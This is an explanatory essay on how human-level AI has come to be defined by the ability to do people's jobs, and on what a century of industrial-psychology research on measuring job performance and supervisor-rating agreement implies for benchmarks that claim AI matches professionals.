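# Is there agreement on what counts as success in a profession, and what does the answer mean for benchmarks of human-level AI?

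## How human-level AI came to be defined by jobs

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what people can do across many activities. Researchers and companies often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they have no agreed test for it. Some define it by how broad a system's cognitive abilities are, or by how quickly the system learns something new. One of the most common definitions is that a system reaches human level when it can do most jobs as well as the people who now do them.

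Jobs are an attractive measure of human-level AI because they cover a wide range of skills, people pay for the work, and employers judge every day whether someone is doing it well. But a definition based on jobs is only as clear as those judgements. Psychologists who study work have argued for about a century over what counts as success in a job and how to measure it, and anyone who claims that AI matches professionals faces the same questions.

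### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. To pass the employment test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ...", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Researchers could track progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, show 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, retail salesperson, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected that colleagues might find the test far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those things.

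Defining human-level AI by jobs appealed to researchers partly because nobody had a more exact definition. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues thought human intelligence so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible. They adopted a version of Nilsson's goal, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", as the best they could agree on.

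The word "professions" entered the definition of human-level AI through a questionnaire. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about 550 AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 when they expected machines to reach a high level of ability, and 170 answered. Müller and Bostrom had found that "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that put some respondents off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by behaviour, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040.

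Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led the largest surveys of AI researchers, which use two definitions of human-level AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They kept Müller and Bostrom's term, high-level machine intelligence, but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined full automation of labor as the point when the same is true of every occupation. For both, they told respondents to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

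One would expect similar dates for the two, since an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task. The researchers put an even chance of the first at 2047 and of the second at 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They mention that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, and that the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Whatever the cause, AI researchers did not answer as though "every task" and "every occupation" were the same thing, which is awkward for anyone who wants to argue from test tasks to jobs. (The dates themselves have aged. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from the participants in its own survey, for AI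 that is better than people at every cognitive task.)

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) suggest that this echoes Nilsson's idea that a human-level system should do what people get paid to do. The charter does not specify which humans, which work, or how to measure the result.

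### Which people, which jobs, and how well

One expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. The complaint was fair, because a typical human cannot perform surgery, and a machine could match that person without being able to operate. If the phrase means a typical surgeon, the machine has to match a trained specialist. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in AI companies' definitions, where "human" could mean the best person at a task, a random person, an average, or humanity as a whole. People also differ in their education and in the tools they can use, as *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out, so a comparison has to specify those too.

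Nilsson's remark that humans do all of those jobs is true of humans collectively but not of any one person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, ran into this problem when it tried to make the employment test more definite. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) proposes a standard list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence, but concedes that probably no human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. A second difficulty is that a licensing exam establishes only that someone is fit to start a job, and employers generally want to know more than that about their workers.

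"Most" is also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should have said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Geographer and retail salesperson count equally under the first reading, but retail salesperson counts for far more under the second because far more people do that job. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by money. In Mann's "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer who has seen its work hires it without knowing that it is an AI. The threshold is 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. The same system could pass under one of these three ways of counting and fail under another.

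Any of these definitions also needs a list of what people do at work. In an early 2025 essay, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, Second Thoughts complained that forecasters were predicting AI that does everything people do when nobody in the field had described what that is. Benchmark makers have since begun to describe it by collecting tasks from working professionals, as OpenAI did for its GDPval test. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the list could ever be complete. They class the charter's definition as "not assessable" because an evaluation would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

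The definitions also differ on how well the machine must do the work. Nilsson wanted jobs done "acceptably", Müller and Bostrom wanted parity with people, OpenAI wants machines to outperform people, and Grace and colleagues want them to be both better and cheaper. A system that drafts passable legal memos for a paralegal's wage might count as a success for Nilsson and a failure for the other three. All four definitions assume a scale for judging how well a job is done, but none provides one. Mann's test comes closest to supplying a standard, by leaving the judgment to whoever is hiring.

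OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to define AGI more precisely, because under their partnership Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through company statements and press reports. According to a December 2024 news report, the companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to count than good work, but it measures something else, since a search engine can earn enormous sums without doing most people's jobs. In October 2025 the companies assigned an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced terms that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison takes to be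 the end of the clause.

The day before that announcement, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI. The company's claim to have reached AGI came a few months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, where executives suggested that this could be the moment when AI equals human capabilities (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

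### What it takes to measure success at work

A more careful claim would be based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. The corresponding idea in the study of work is the criterion, the standard for judging a worker's success, such as a supervisor's rating or a sales record.

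A measure's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. It is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it or when a different person applies it. It is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. A typing test for receptionists may be very reliable, giving a person nearly the same score on Monday and Tuesday, but still predict poorly who will be a good receptionist, because much of the job is dealing with visitors.

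A test's validity depends on who takes it as well as on what is in it. Test makers designed most exams to distinguish between human candidates, and Ernest Davis, in a chapter published by the OECD, warns that such exams can mislead when the candidate is an AI system. For example, examiners can assume that a person who passes the written exam for truck drivers can see the road and notice a strange noise from the engine, but they cannot assume this of a chatbot with the same score. Majumdar adds that a benchmark score describes performance on the mixture of tasks that the test makers chose, and that any wider claim needs a further argument.

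"Success in a profession" can also mean either job performance, which is how well someone does the work, or career success, which is what the person gets out of it, such as pay, promotion and satisfaction. Someone can easily have one without the other. An excellent nurse may stay on the same ward for thirty years, and a mediocre manager may rise because posts fall vacant at the right time. Claims about AI mainly concern job performance, since a software system has no career and the definitions are about work done. The definitions still involve money, through "economically valuable work" and money-weighted jobs, but they use it to decide which jobs count, not whether anyone has done them well.

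### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose two teachers mark the same essay, and one gives it 70 out of 100 and the other 50. This can happen in two quite different ways.

The teachers may share a standard but apply it inconsistently. One may have been tired, or may have just read a brilliant essay and marked the next one down. This is disagreement in judgement, and averaging reduces it. If a single marking is typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average of 25 markings is typically off by about 2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of markings.

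Teachers may also disagree about a mark because they want different things from an essay. One rewards a bold argument, while another cares about spelling and structure. Adding more teachers doesn't remove this disagreement about standards. If half the teachers in a district like bold arguments and would give the essay 70, and the other half would give it 50, the average over a hundred of them would be about 60, which none of them thinks is the right mark. Recruiting more teachers who like bold arguments would raise the average, even though the essay is the same.

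When teachers give the same essay different marks, having each of them mark it again a month later helps to show whether they judge inconsistently or hold different standards. Inconsistent teachers will disagree with their own earlier marks, while teachers with different standards will each roughly repeat theirs. Most real panels show some of both. When AI is being evaluated, hiring more graders can deal with inconsistency, but if standards conflict, somebody has to choose one, and whether the AI "matches professionals" may depend on that choice.

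### From a profession to a headline

Between a profession and a sentence such as "AI matches paralegals" there are six steps:

1. Define success. Somebody decides what a good paralegal does (accurate research, deadlines met, clients who know what is going on) and how much each part matters.
2. Measure it. Somebody picks a criterion, perhaps the supervising lawyer's rating, or a count of filings that the court accepted.
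3. Choose tasks. Test makers select work that fits into a test. Drafting a memo fits well. Spending three weeks coaxing a reluctant witness to return a call does not.
4. Grade. Experts, or another AI system, judge the finished pieces of work.
5. Compare with people. The testers recruit particular paralegals, with a certain amount of experience, and give them a certain amount of time.
6. Conclude. Somebody turns the result into a statement about paralegals, or about professionals in general.

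The final claim is no stronger than the weakest of these steps, because care at one step does not make up for a failure at another. Careful grading cannot fix a test that leaves out the reluctant witness. Even a perfect set of tasks cannot support a claim about experienced paralegals if the people in the comparison were students. Disagreement about standards can do damage both when somebody defines success and when graders fall back on their own ideas of good work. A team that starts building a benchmark at the third step, with a set of tasks, has already assumed some answer to the first two.

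## Why psychologists could not settle on one measure of doing a job well

The criterion problem is psychologists' name for the difficulty of deciding what counts as success in a job and how to measure it. They ran into it while building hiring tests. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991), a review for the US National Research Council, describes employers early in the twentieth century struggling with accidents and with workers who soon quit. These employers knew they wanted fewer accidents and resignations, so psychologists concentrated on finding tests that would predict them.

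Professional work offered no such obvious target. An early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, raises the question "What constitutes success as a doctor, a journalist, or a clergyman?" It describes a study of Harvard's class of 1894 that first required a basis for comparing men in many occupations, each perhaps with its own standard of success.

By the middle of the century psychologists had run hundreds of studies of how well tests predicted success at work, but they had generally taken much more care over the tests than over the measure of success. In 1946 Jenkins complained that psychologists had treated criteria (the measures of success) as "either given of God or just to be found lying about" (quoted in Dailey's 1990 thesis, *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*).

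### The ultimate criterion

Robert Thorndike's *Personnel Selection* (1949) starts from an ideal, the "ultimate criterion", which includes everything that ultimately defines success in a job. For an accountant, it might include every set of accounts they prepared over their career, which clients stayed or left, the junior staff they trained, and the fraud they caught that a less curious colleague would have missed. Nobody could collect all of this, and some of it is never recorded. Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, define the ultimate criterion as an indicator of someone's total contribution to the organization's goals, and add that "no such indicator exists".

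According to Dailey, the idea is still useful because it makes researchers spell out what a measure should represent before they choose one. Thorndike defined a measure's relevance as how closely it matches the true ranking of workers by success. Nobody knows that ranking, so researchers can't calculate a measure's relevance and have to argue for it.

Hiring tests are easier to check than measures of job success. A psychologist can test applicants, wait a year, and see whether those who scored well get better ratings from their supervisors. Checking the ratings in the same way would require a better measure of success, which would itself need to be checked against a better one. Gottfredson found that there is generally no empirical standard against which to make the final check. Gottfredson also writes that anyone who asks a group of workers in the same job to suggest measures for it will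 see how hard it is for them to reach a consensus. In 1957 the psychologist Wherry summed up the state of the field as "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully", and Gottfredson thought the comment still apt more than thirty years later.

### Four faults in a measure

Researchers cannot compare a measure with the ultimate criterion, but they can at least look for the ways measures usually go wrong. Brogden and Taylor (1950) classified these in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, after complaining that psychologists had given "little attention and less effort" to how criteria are built. The four faults they identified still appear in teaching material such as *Criterion Theory and Development*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.

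Suppose an accounting firm wants to know which of its accountants are good at the job, and starts by counting the tax returns each one completes in a year. The count leaves out whether the returns are correct and whether the clients come back. This is criterion deficiency, which means that the measure omits part of doing the job well.

The count also depends on the clients. An accountant whose clients keep tidy books will finish more returns than an equally good colleague whose clients bring in disorganized receipts. Criterion contamination occurs when a measure reflects something other than how well a person does the job, as it does here. Supervisors' ratings would introduce other contaminants. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports research finding that height and facial attractiveness influence such ratings.

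Next, the firm has supervisors rate accuracy from 1 to 10. Moving from 4 to 5 may mean a few fewer typing slips, while moving from 9 to 10 may mean catching an error that would have cost a client a large fine. Brogden and Taylor call this difference between steps scale unit bias. Anyone who averages the ratings treats the steps as equal.

Finally, the firm combines accuracy, speed and client relations into one score, with speed counting for 80%. The score now includes everything that matters, but a fast, careless accountant ranks highest. This is criterion distortion, in which the parts of a measure are given the wrong weights.

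People can accept all four definitions and still disagree about whether a particular measure has any of the faults. A firm that thinks of accounting as getting the numbers right would call an accountant's popularity with clients a contaminant, while a firm that depends on repeat business would call a measure deficient if it left popularity out. Saying that a measure has the wrong weights likewise assumes that somebody knows the right ones.

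### Sixteen measures of the same proficiency

The US military tried harder than almost anyone to solve this problem. In the 1980s, its Job Performance Measurement Project set out to check whether enlistment standards selected recruits who would do their jobs well. This required a good way to measure job performance, and according to Gottfredson, the project developed at least 16 types of measure.

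Seven of these measured performance on specific tasks, using methods such as work samples (in which people do part of the job while an examiner scores them), computer simulations and supervisors' ratings of particular tasks. The other nine were broader ratings, in which three groups of raters each judged people on clusters of tasks, kinds of behaviour and overall effectiveness.

All 16 measures were supposed to assess technical proficiency for the same purpose, but Gottfredson thought that choosing between them was more than a technical matter of cost and precision. Measures designed to capture exactly the same thing are unlikely to do so, and someone who picks one is probably choosing between meaningfully different kinds of performance. For example, a work sample shows what people can do when an examiner is watching, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary day.

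Gottfredson lists several other choices of this kind. An organization may value initiative or strict adherence to procedure. It may want a high average or a low share of unacceptable work, and an accountant who is usually brilliant but botches one return in twenty would do well on the average and badly on the share. Sometimes researchers cannot directly measure the performance that matters most, such as combat, and usually have to find a substitute. Psychologists can work out how the measures differ, but choosing between them is a matter of "economic judgment and social values".

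### One score or several

If a job has several parts, a researcher can combine their scores or keep them separate. Dailey illustrates the difference with a student's grades. A grade point average is a single score for success at college, while the list of grades shows that the student is good at chemistry and poor at French.

Many early psychologists wanted a single score. Toops insisted in 1944 that each worker needed one, because psychologists used it to construct and validate their tests. Hiring is also a single decision, so a manager who receives five separate scores will have to combine them anyway, probably by a method nobody else can inspect.

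Brogden and Taylor proposed combining the scores by converting them all into money. An error that an accountant corrected would be worth the penalty it avoided, and an hour saved would be worth an hour's fee. This "dollar criterion" would fix two of the four faults they had identified, because a dollar is the same size everywhere on the scale and prices supply the weights. But Nagle pointed out in 1953 that many kinds of success have no price that anyone can work out. For example, a firm would find it hard to put a dollar value on an accountant's patience in explaining things to trainees.

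Anyone using the dollar criterion must also decide whose dollars count. An accountant who refuses to approve a client's misleading accounts may lose the firm a large fee and still have done the job well. A salesperson's success may be almost entirely a matter of what the employer gains, but many professionals have duties to patients, clients or the public that can cost the employer money.

Marvin Dunnette argued in 1963 that success in a job has several dimensions, so researchers should stop looking for a single criterion. Ghiselli had argued in 1956 that even the simplest tasks have no general factor, meaning no common element that would justify one overall score. Cattell compared adding up unrelated measures to saying that ten men plus two bottles of beer equal two men plus ten bottles. Guion would allow a combined score only when its parts are highly correlated and so more or less measure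 the same thing.

Schmidt and Kaplan noticed in 1971 that the two sides had different aims. Those who wanted a single score were trying to help employers make profitable decisions, while those who wanted separate scores were also trying to understand the work itself. They recommended combining the scores to make decisions and studying them separately to understand the work. This advice is sensible, but anyone who follows it still has to find weights for the combined score.

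In 1936 Edgerton and Kolbe listed six ways to weight the measures, one based on experts' opinions and five on calculation. Nagle objected that the calculated weights have little to do with importance. Giving more weight to the more reliable measures, for instance, favours whatever is easy to measure consistently, whether or not it matters. Choosing weights so that a hiring test best predicts the combined score is backwards, because it fits the definition of success to the test. Nagle concluded that experts' judgement was the only defensible method, but there is also no external standard for deciding whose judgement is good.

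Dailey studied one narrow skill, handling money and giving change, among 157 bank tellers at 35 branches. The study used five measures of it over three months: total cash overages, total cash shortages, the number of such mistakes, customer complaints, and a supervisor's rating of this skill alone. Total overages and total shortages had a correlation of 0.94, where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. No other pair had a correlation above 0.27, and the supervisor's rating was almost unrelated to either cash total.

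Some of this may be noise, since complaints are uncommon and three months is a short time to observe them. But because the correlations were weak, the choice of weights affected the totals. When Dailey weighted each measure by how much it had in common with the others, overages and shortages got the largest weights, mainly because they duplicated each other. Other methods weighted every measure equally or favoured those that had least in common with the rest. Dailey found that the resulting totals differed statistically and in what they meant, and concluded that choosing and combining criteria is a matter of "judgment and individual estimations". This is unlikely to be easier for a whole profession than for giving change.

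### Behaviour or results

In the 1980s, researchers began to shift from looking for the best single indicator toward describing what job performance consists of. Much of the evidence came from the US Army's Project A, which Campbell and Wiernik describe. The project's researchers developed more than 100 indicators of performance for each of a sample of entry-level jobs, and collected data on two cohorts of 10,000 soldiers at three points in their service. For entry-level soldiers, they found five groups of indicators that tended to go together: skill at the core of one's own job, general soldiering skill, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and military bearing. Much the same groups appeared in different Army occupations and in the cohort that followed three years later.

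John Campbell and colleagues expanded this into a description for civilian jobs as well, with eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What it might mean for an accountant |
|---|---|
| Technical skill specific to the job | Preparing correct accounts |
| Technical skill not specific to the job | Using the firm's record-keeping system |
| Communication | Writing a letter that the client understands |
| Effort and initiative | Staying with a discrepancy until it is explained |
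| Personal discipline | Keeping to the rules on confidentiality |
| Helping colleagues and the team | Covering for someone in the busy season |
| Supervision and leadership | Training a junior accountant |
| Management and administration | Planning the year's audits |

Everything in the table is something an accountant does. Campbell and Wiernik define performance as the actions people take that contribute to an organization's goals, and distinguish it from results such as sales or salary, which also depend on things outside the person's control. For example, a good accountant can lose clients in a recession. But they are willing to count a result as performance if the person controls it almost completely.

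Bernardin and Beatty took the opposite view in 1984. They defined performance as the record of outcomes that someone produces in a job over a given period, as Viswesvaran and Ones report in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (2000). Related work rates those outcomes on quality, quantity, timeliness, cost-effectiveness, need for supervision and effect on other people. This fits with how clients think, since they care more about whether the tax return was correct and on time than about the effort behind it.

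Defining performance as behaviour protects workers from being judged on their luck, but somebody then has to observe the behaviour and decide which of it matters. Campbell and Wiernik accept this. They count an action as performance only if it serves the organization's goals, and they acknowledge that an organization may have several goals, which may change or conflict. Their definition therefore leaves an important part of the criterion problem to whoever has the authority to set the goals.

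### Whether good workers are good at everything

The weights would matter much less if workers who were good at one part of a job were usually good at the rest. Campbell thought the eight dimensions were distinct enough that employees would rank differently on each. Chockalingam Viswesvaran's evidence suggests they overlap a good deal.

Viswesvaran collected 486 measures of job performance from published articles, and two people working independently sorted them into ten dimensions, including productivity, quality, effort, job knowledge and leadership. More than 300 studies had reported correlations between these dimensions, and the correlations were all positive. Viswesvaran and Ones report that the dimensions shared over 50% of the variation between workers. Statisticians call this shared part a general factor. It contradicts Ghiselli's claim and gives those who favour a single score something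 to measure.

Most of these data are ratings, and raters are prone to halo, which means that someone who likes a worker may mark that worker up on everything. The dimensions would then be correlated in the ratings even if they were not in the work. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones tested this with 90 years of studies in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (2005). They found that halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33% when the rater was a supervisor and by 63% when the rater was a colleague. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance.

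That figure describes performance as error-free ratings would show it, and no employer has such ratings. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, cite a much lower number from the same analysis, 27.4%, for the general factor in the uncorrected correlations between different raters. They also mention that comparing raters cannot remove a bias the raters share. If all the supervisors in a firm are prejudiced against the same group, their ratings will agree, and the prejudice will look like a real difference in the workers' performance.

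So a general factor probably exists, and raters probably exaggerate it. Viswesvaran and Ones think that general mental ability and conscientiousness explain part of it, since both would help with almost any kind of work, but they say that researchers have not agreed on what the factor means. They also warn against treating the separate dimensions as redundant. A more recent study of a workplace questionnaire, *Can a general factor be derived from employees' responses to items*, also found a general factor, along with narrower dimensions that carried information of their own.

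### Agreement on the dimensions and disagreement on the weights

Campbell and Wiernik believe that researchers have reached a "near consensus" on the broad dimensions of performance and that most of the apparent disagreement is about names. For example, one group studied "organizational citizenship behavior", such as helping colleagues and putting up with poor conditions, and divided it into as many as 30 facets. Another group studied "contextual performance", and both now accept that they were describing practically the same thing.

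Other researchers see less agreement. Carpini, Parker and Griffin (2017), in *A look back and a leap forward*, describe research on performance as a set of disconnected literatures, each with its own concepts. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* finds some consensus that performance is behaviour and has several dimensions, but "wide discrepancies" in which dimensions researchers propose. Campbell and Wiernik reach their near consensus partly by excluding quality and productivity, which they consider ways of measuring work and not kinds of behaviour, whereas Viswesvaran includes both among his ten dimensions. Still, hardly anyone in this literature would deny that an accountant's technical skill, effort, communication and treatment of colleagues matter to performance.

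Psychologists have reached no comparable agreement on how much each dimension should count. In his own model, Campbell says only that the importance of the eight dimensions differs between occupations. Gottfredson suggests that dealing well with people probably matters more in management and social work than in clerical work or crafts, which is plausible but doesn't provide numerical weights. Even within one occupation, changing the weights can change which worker ranks higher.

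Suppose that a firm scores two accountants out of 10 on three dimensions.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Client relations | Total with weights of 60/20/20 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Accountant B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.6 | 7 |

If accuracy makes up 60% of the total and speed and client relations 20% each, A is the better accountant. If all three count equally, B is. As long as speed and client relations have equal weights, A wins when accuracy counts for more than half the total, B wins when it counts for less, and they tie at half. A firm that audits banks and a firm that does the books for local shops could reasonably disagree about who is better even if they agreed on every score in the table, so measuring the accountants more precisely would not help. They would be disagreeing about standards, like two teachers when one wants a bold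 argument and the other wants good spelling.

Psychologists disagree about who should decide how much each dimension of performance counts, even within a single organization. Foster and colleagues suggest finding out how much weight each supervisor gives each dimension and matching applicants to supervisors accordingly. Cucina and Hayes, in *E Pluribus Unum?* (2024), reply that people work for an organization, not for one supervisor. Cashiers may have several supervisors in a single shift, and under the proposal a shop would need a separate hiring standard for each vacancy. Cucina and Hayes would count only the aspects of performance on which supervisors agree. That is fairer to applicants, but it settles the matter by leaving out whatever the supervisors disagree about. Austin and Villanova (1992), reviewing 75 years of work on the criterion problem, had already noted a growing recognition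 of "multiple perspectives and competing values" in how people view performance.

The ranking of A and B depends on the weights because each is strong where the other is weak. An accountant with 9 for accuracy and 8 for the other two would rank above both under any weights. The general factor makes such clear cases more common. If the three scores follow bell curves with the same spread and have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the two sets of weights in the table will rank roughly one pair of accountants in eleven differently. If the scores are unrelated, the figure rises to one pair in six.

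This protection comes from a pattern among people that an AI system may not share. Human accountants who are accurate also tend to be reasonably good with clients. An AI system may be faster than any of them and about as accurate as the best, but unable to keep a nervous client from leaving. The more uneven its abilities are, the more the answer to whether it "matches accountants" depends on how someone chose to weight them.

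## How far supervisors agree about the same worker

An employer can ask a supervisor how good a worker is instead of specifying how to weigh each part of the job. The supervisor then decides how much each part counts, usually without explaining why. Supervisors' ratings are the most common measure of job performance in research, so much of what psychologists know about good workers is about workers whom supervisors rate highly. Anyone who uses these ratings to compare an AI system with "good accountants" is assuming that a different supervisor would have picked the same accountants.

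### How a rating comes about

Supervisors normally rate a worker by filling in a form. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022) describes a British scheme whose form had about ten statements for each of 24 qualities. Supervisors marked how far they agreed with each statement, such as "Gives ongoing and constructive performance-related feedback", on a scale from 1 to 6. Averaging the marks gives a score for each quality, and averaging those scores gives an overall score.

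Supervisors base their scores on memory, on the part of the job they happened to see, and on their own idea of good work, so the scores are less precise than they look. Supervisors may also score generously to keep the peace or to get a valued accountant a raise.

Researchers measure how much a score depends on who gives it by calculating interrater reliability, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same workers. If two partners in a firm rate the same 50 accountants, the correlation can be 1 even when one partner gives every accountant exactly one point less than the other does, because it depends only on whether their scores rise and fall together. But in most studies no two supervisors know all the workers, so researchers use a different pair of supervisors for each worker. A harsh supervisor then lowers only some workers' scores, which reduces the correlation.

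A reliability of 0.65 means that two supervisors' ratings share 65% of their variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The other 35% is peculiar to one supervisor. The correlation alone cannot show whether it comes from carelessness, favouritism, an unusual standard, or something true about the worker that the other supervisor never saw.

### The estimates

For many years the standard figure for agreement between supervisors was 0.52. It came from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), which combined 40 samples with 14,650 workers in total. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) defended the figure by listing five other estimates, ranging from 0.45 to 0.60.

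Psychologists had a practical reason to argue about this number. To estimate how well a hiring test would predict error-free ratings, they often divide the test's correlation with supervisors' ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. This correction raises the correlation more when supervisors agree less. A correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 if the reliability is 0.52, but only 0.28 if it is 0.80.

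Two newer studies put agreement higher than the 1996 analysis did. Most of the workers in that analysis came from a single large study, which strongly influenced the average. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 samples with a method that stops the largest ones from dominating, and found an average of 0.65. Agreement was lower for managers, at 0.57, than for other workers, at 0.68. The paper recommends that researchers use a figure for the particular kind of job instead of the overall average.

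Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection to the older figure in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*. Some of the earlier studies compared ratings from a worker's direct supervisor with those from a more senior leader, who might barely know the worker. Speer and colleagues kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker, and also found an average of 0.65. The average was 0.67 for ratings given for research and 0.60 for those given as part of running the organization. One would expect this difference if supervisors have other aims when a rating has consequences.

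The two studies probably share some samples, so their matching averages are not fully independent evidence. Still, 0.65 is now a better estimate than 0.52 for supervisors in general. The newer figure for managers is not far above the old one, and many professional jobs may be more like management than routine work, where a supervisor can see most of what a worker produces.

Workers and their supervisors agree much less. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, Heidemeier and Moser (2009) combined 115 samples totaling 37,752 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after statistical correction. Workers in Western countries rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors rated them.

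### What a correlation of 0.65 means for two workers

A correlation is easier to picture as the chance that two raters agree on which of two randomly chosen workers is better. If the scores follow bell curves, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the raters' scores and the arcsine is in radians. The chance is 50% when *r* is 0 and rises to 100% when *r* is 1.

| Raters | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
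|---|---|---|
| A worker and a supervisor | 0.22 | 57% |
| Two supervisors, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | 67% |
| Two supervisors of a manager | 0.57 | 69% |
| Two supervisors, newer estimate | 0.65 | 73% |
| Two supervisors of a non-manager | 0.68 | 74% |

So two supervisors disagree more than a quarter of the time about which of two workers is better. Many of these pairs are close, and supervisors would agree much more often about an excellent accountant and a terrible one. But the same formula also implies that, for 27% of workers, one supervisor would rate the worker above the typical worker and the other would rate them below. This is a problem for definitions of human-level AI that use a "typical human" as the standard.

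### How much of a rating is about the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to work out what the scores reflect. They used ratings of about 4,500 managers in two data sets. Each manager had ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. With this many ratings, researchers can separate what different raters agree on from tendencies found only in one rater's scores.

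Individual raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in managers' scores in one set of data and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error accounted for most of the rest. A manager's score therefore depended more on who gave it than on how the manager performed.

Later researchers questioned this division, because a rater's role can also affect the score. A manager's bosses and subordinates may see the manager differently, and researchers who do not measure the effects of role and individual rater separately can mistake one for the other. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, found a substantial effect of role and a large effect of the individual rater.

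In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (2020), Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues thought that Scullen and colleagues might have been misled by their statistical model, and that Hoffman and colleagues had used a simplified account of who rated whom. They analysed ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 managers at firms in banking, retail and other industries. This time the raters' roles had a large effect on the ratings, and the individual raters had a small one. But in their 2022 paper, Jackson and colleagues looked at supervisors alone and found that differences between raters generally accounted for more of the variance than differences between workers did.

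| Year | Who gave the ratings | Share due to the worker | Share due to the rater's role | Share due to the individual rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Bosses, peers, subordinates and the managers themselves | 21–25% | Small | 53–62% |
| 2010 | People in several roles | 3.5% | 22% | 58% |
| 2020 | Bosses, peers, subordinates and others | 27–39% | 31–58% | 4–17% |
| 2022 | Supervisors only | 28–50% | Not measured | 49–70% |

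The worker's share in 2000 includes performance on particular parts of the job, while the other three shares cover only general performance. The ranges for 2020 and 2022 depend partly on how many separate marks the researchers averaged. At the manufacturer, for instance, the supervisor and the worker each accounted for about half the variance in overall scores.

The 2020 and 2022 results come from the same data. They appear to conflict because each percentage is a share of the variance included in that analysis. Once the researchers removed ratings from peers and subordinates, the differences between roles disappeared, and differences between supervisors made up a larger share of the remaining variance.

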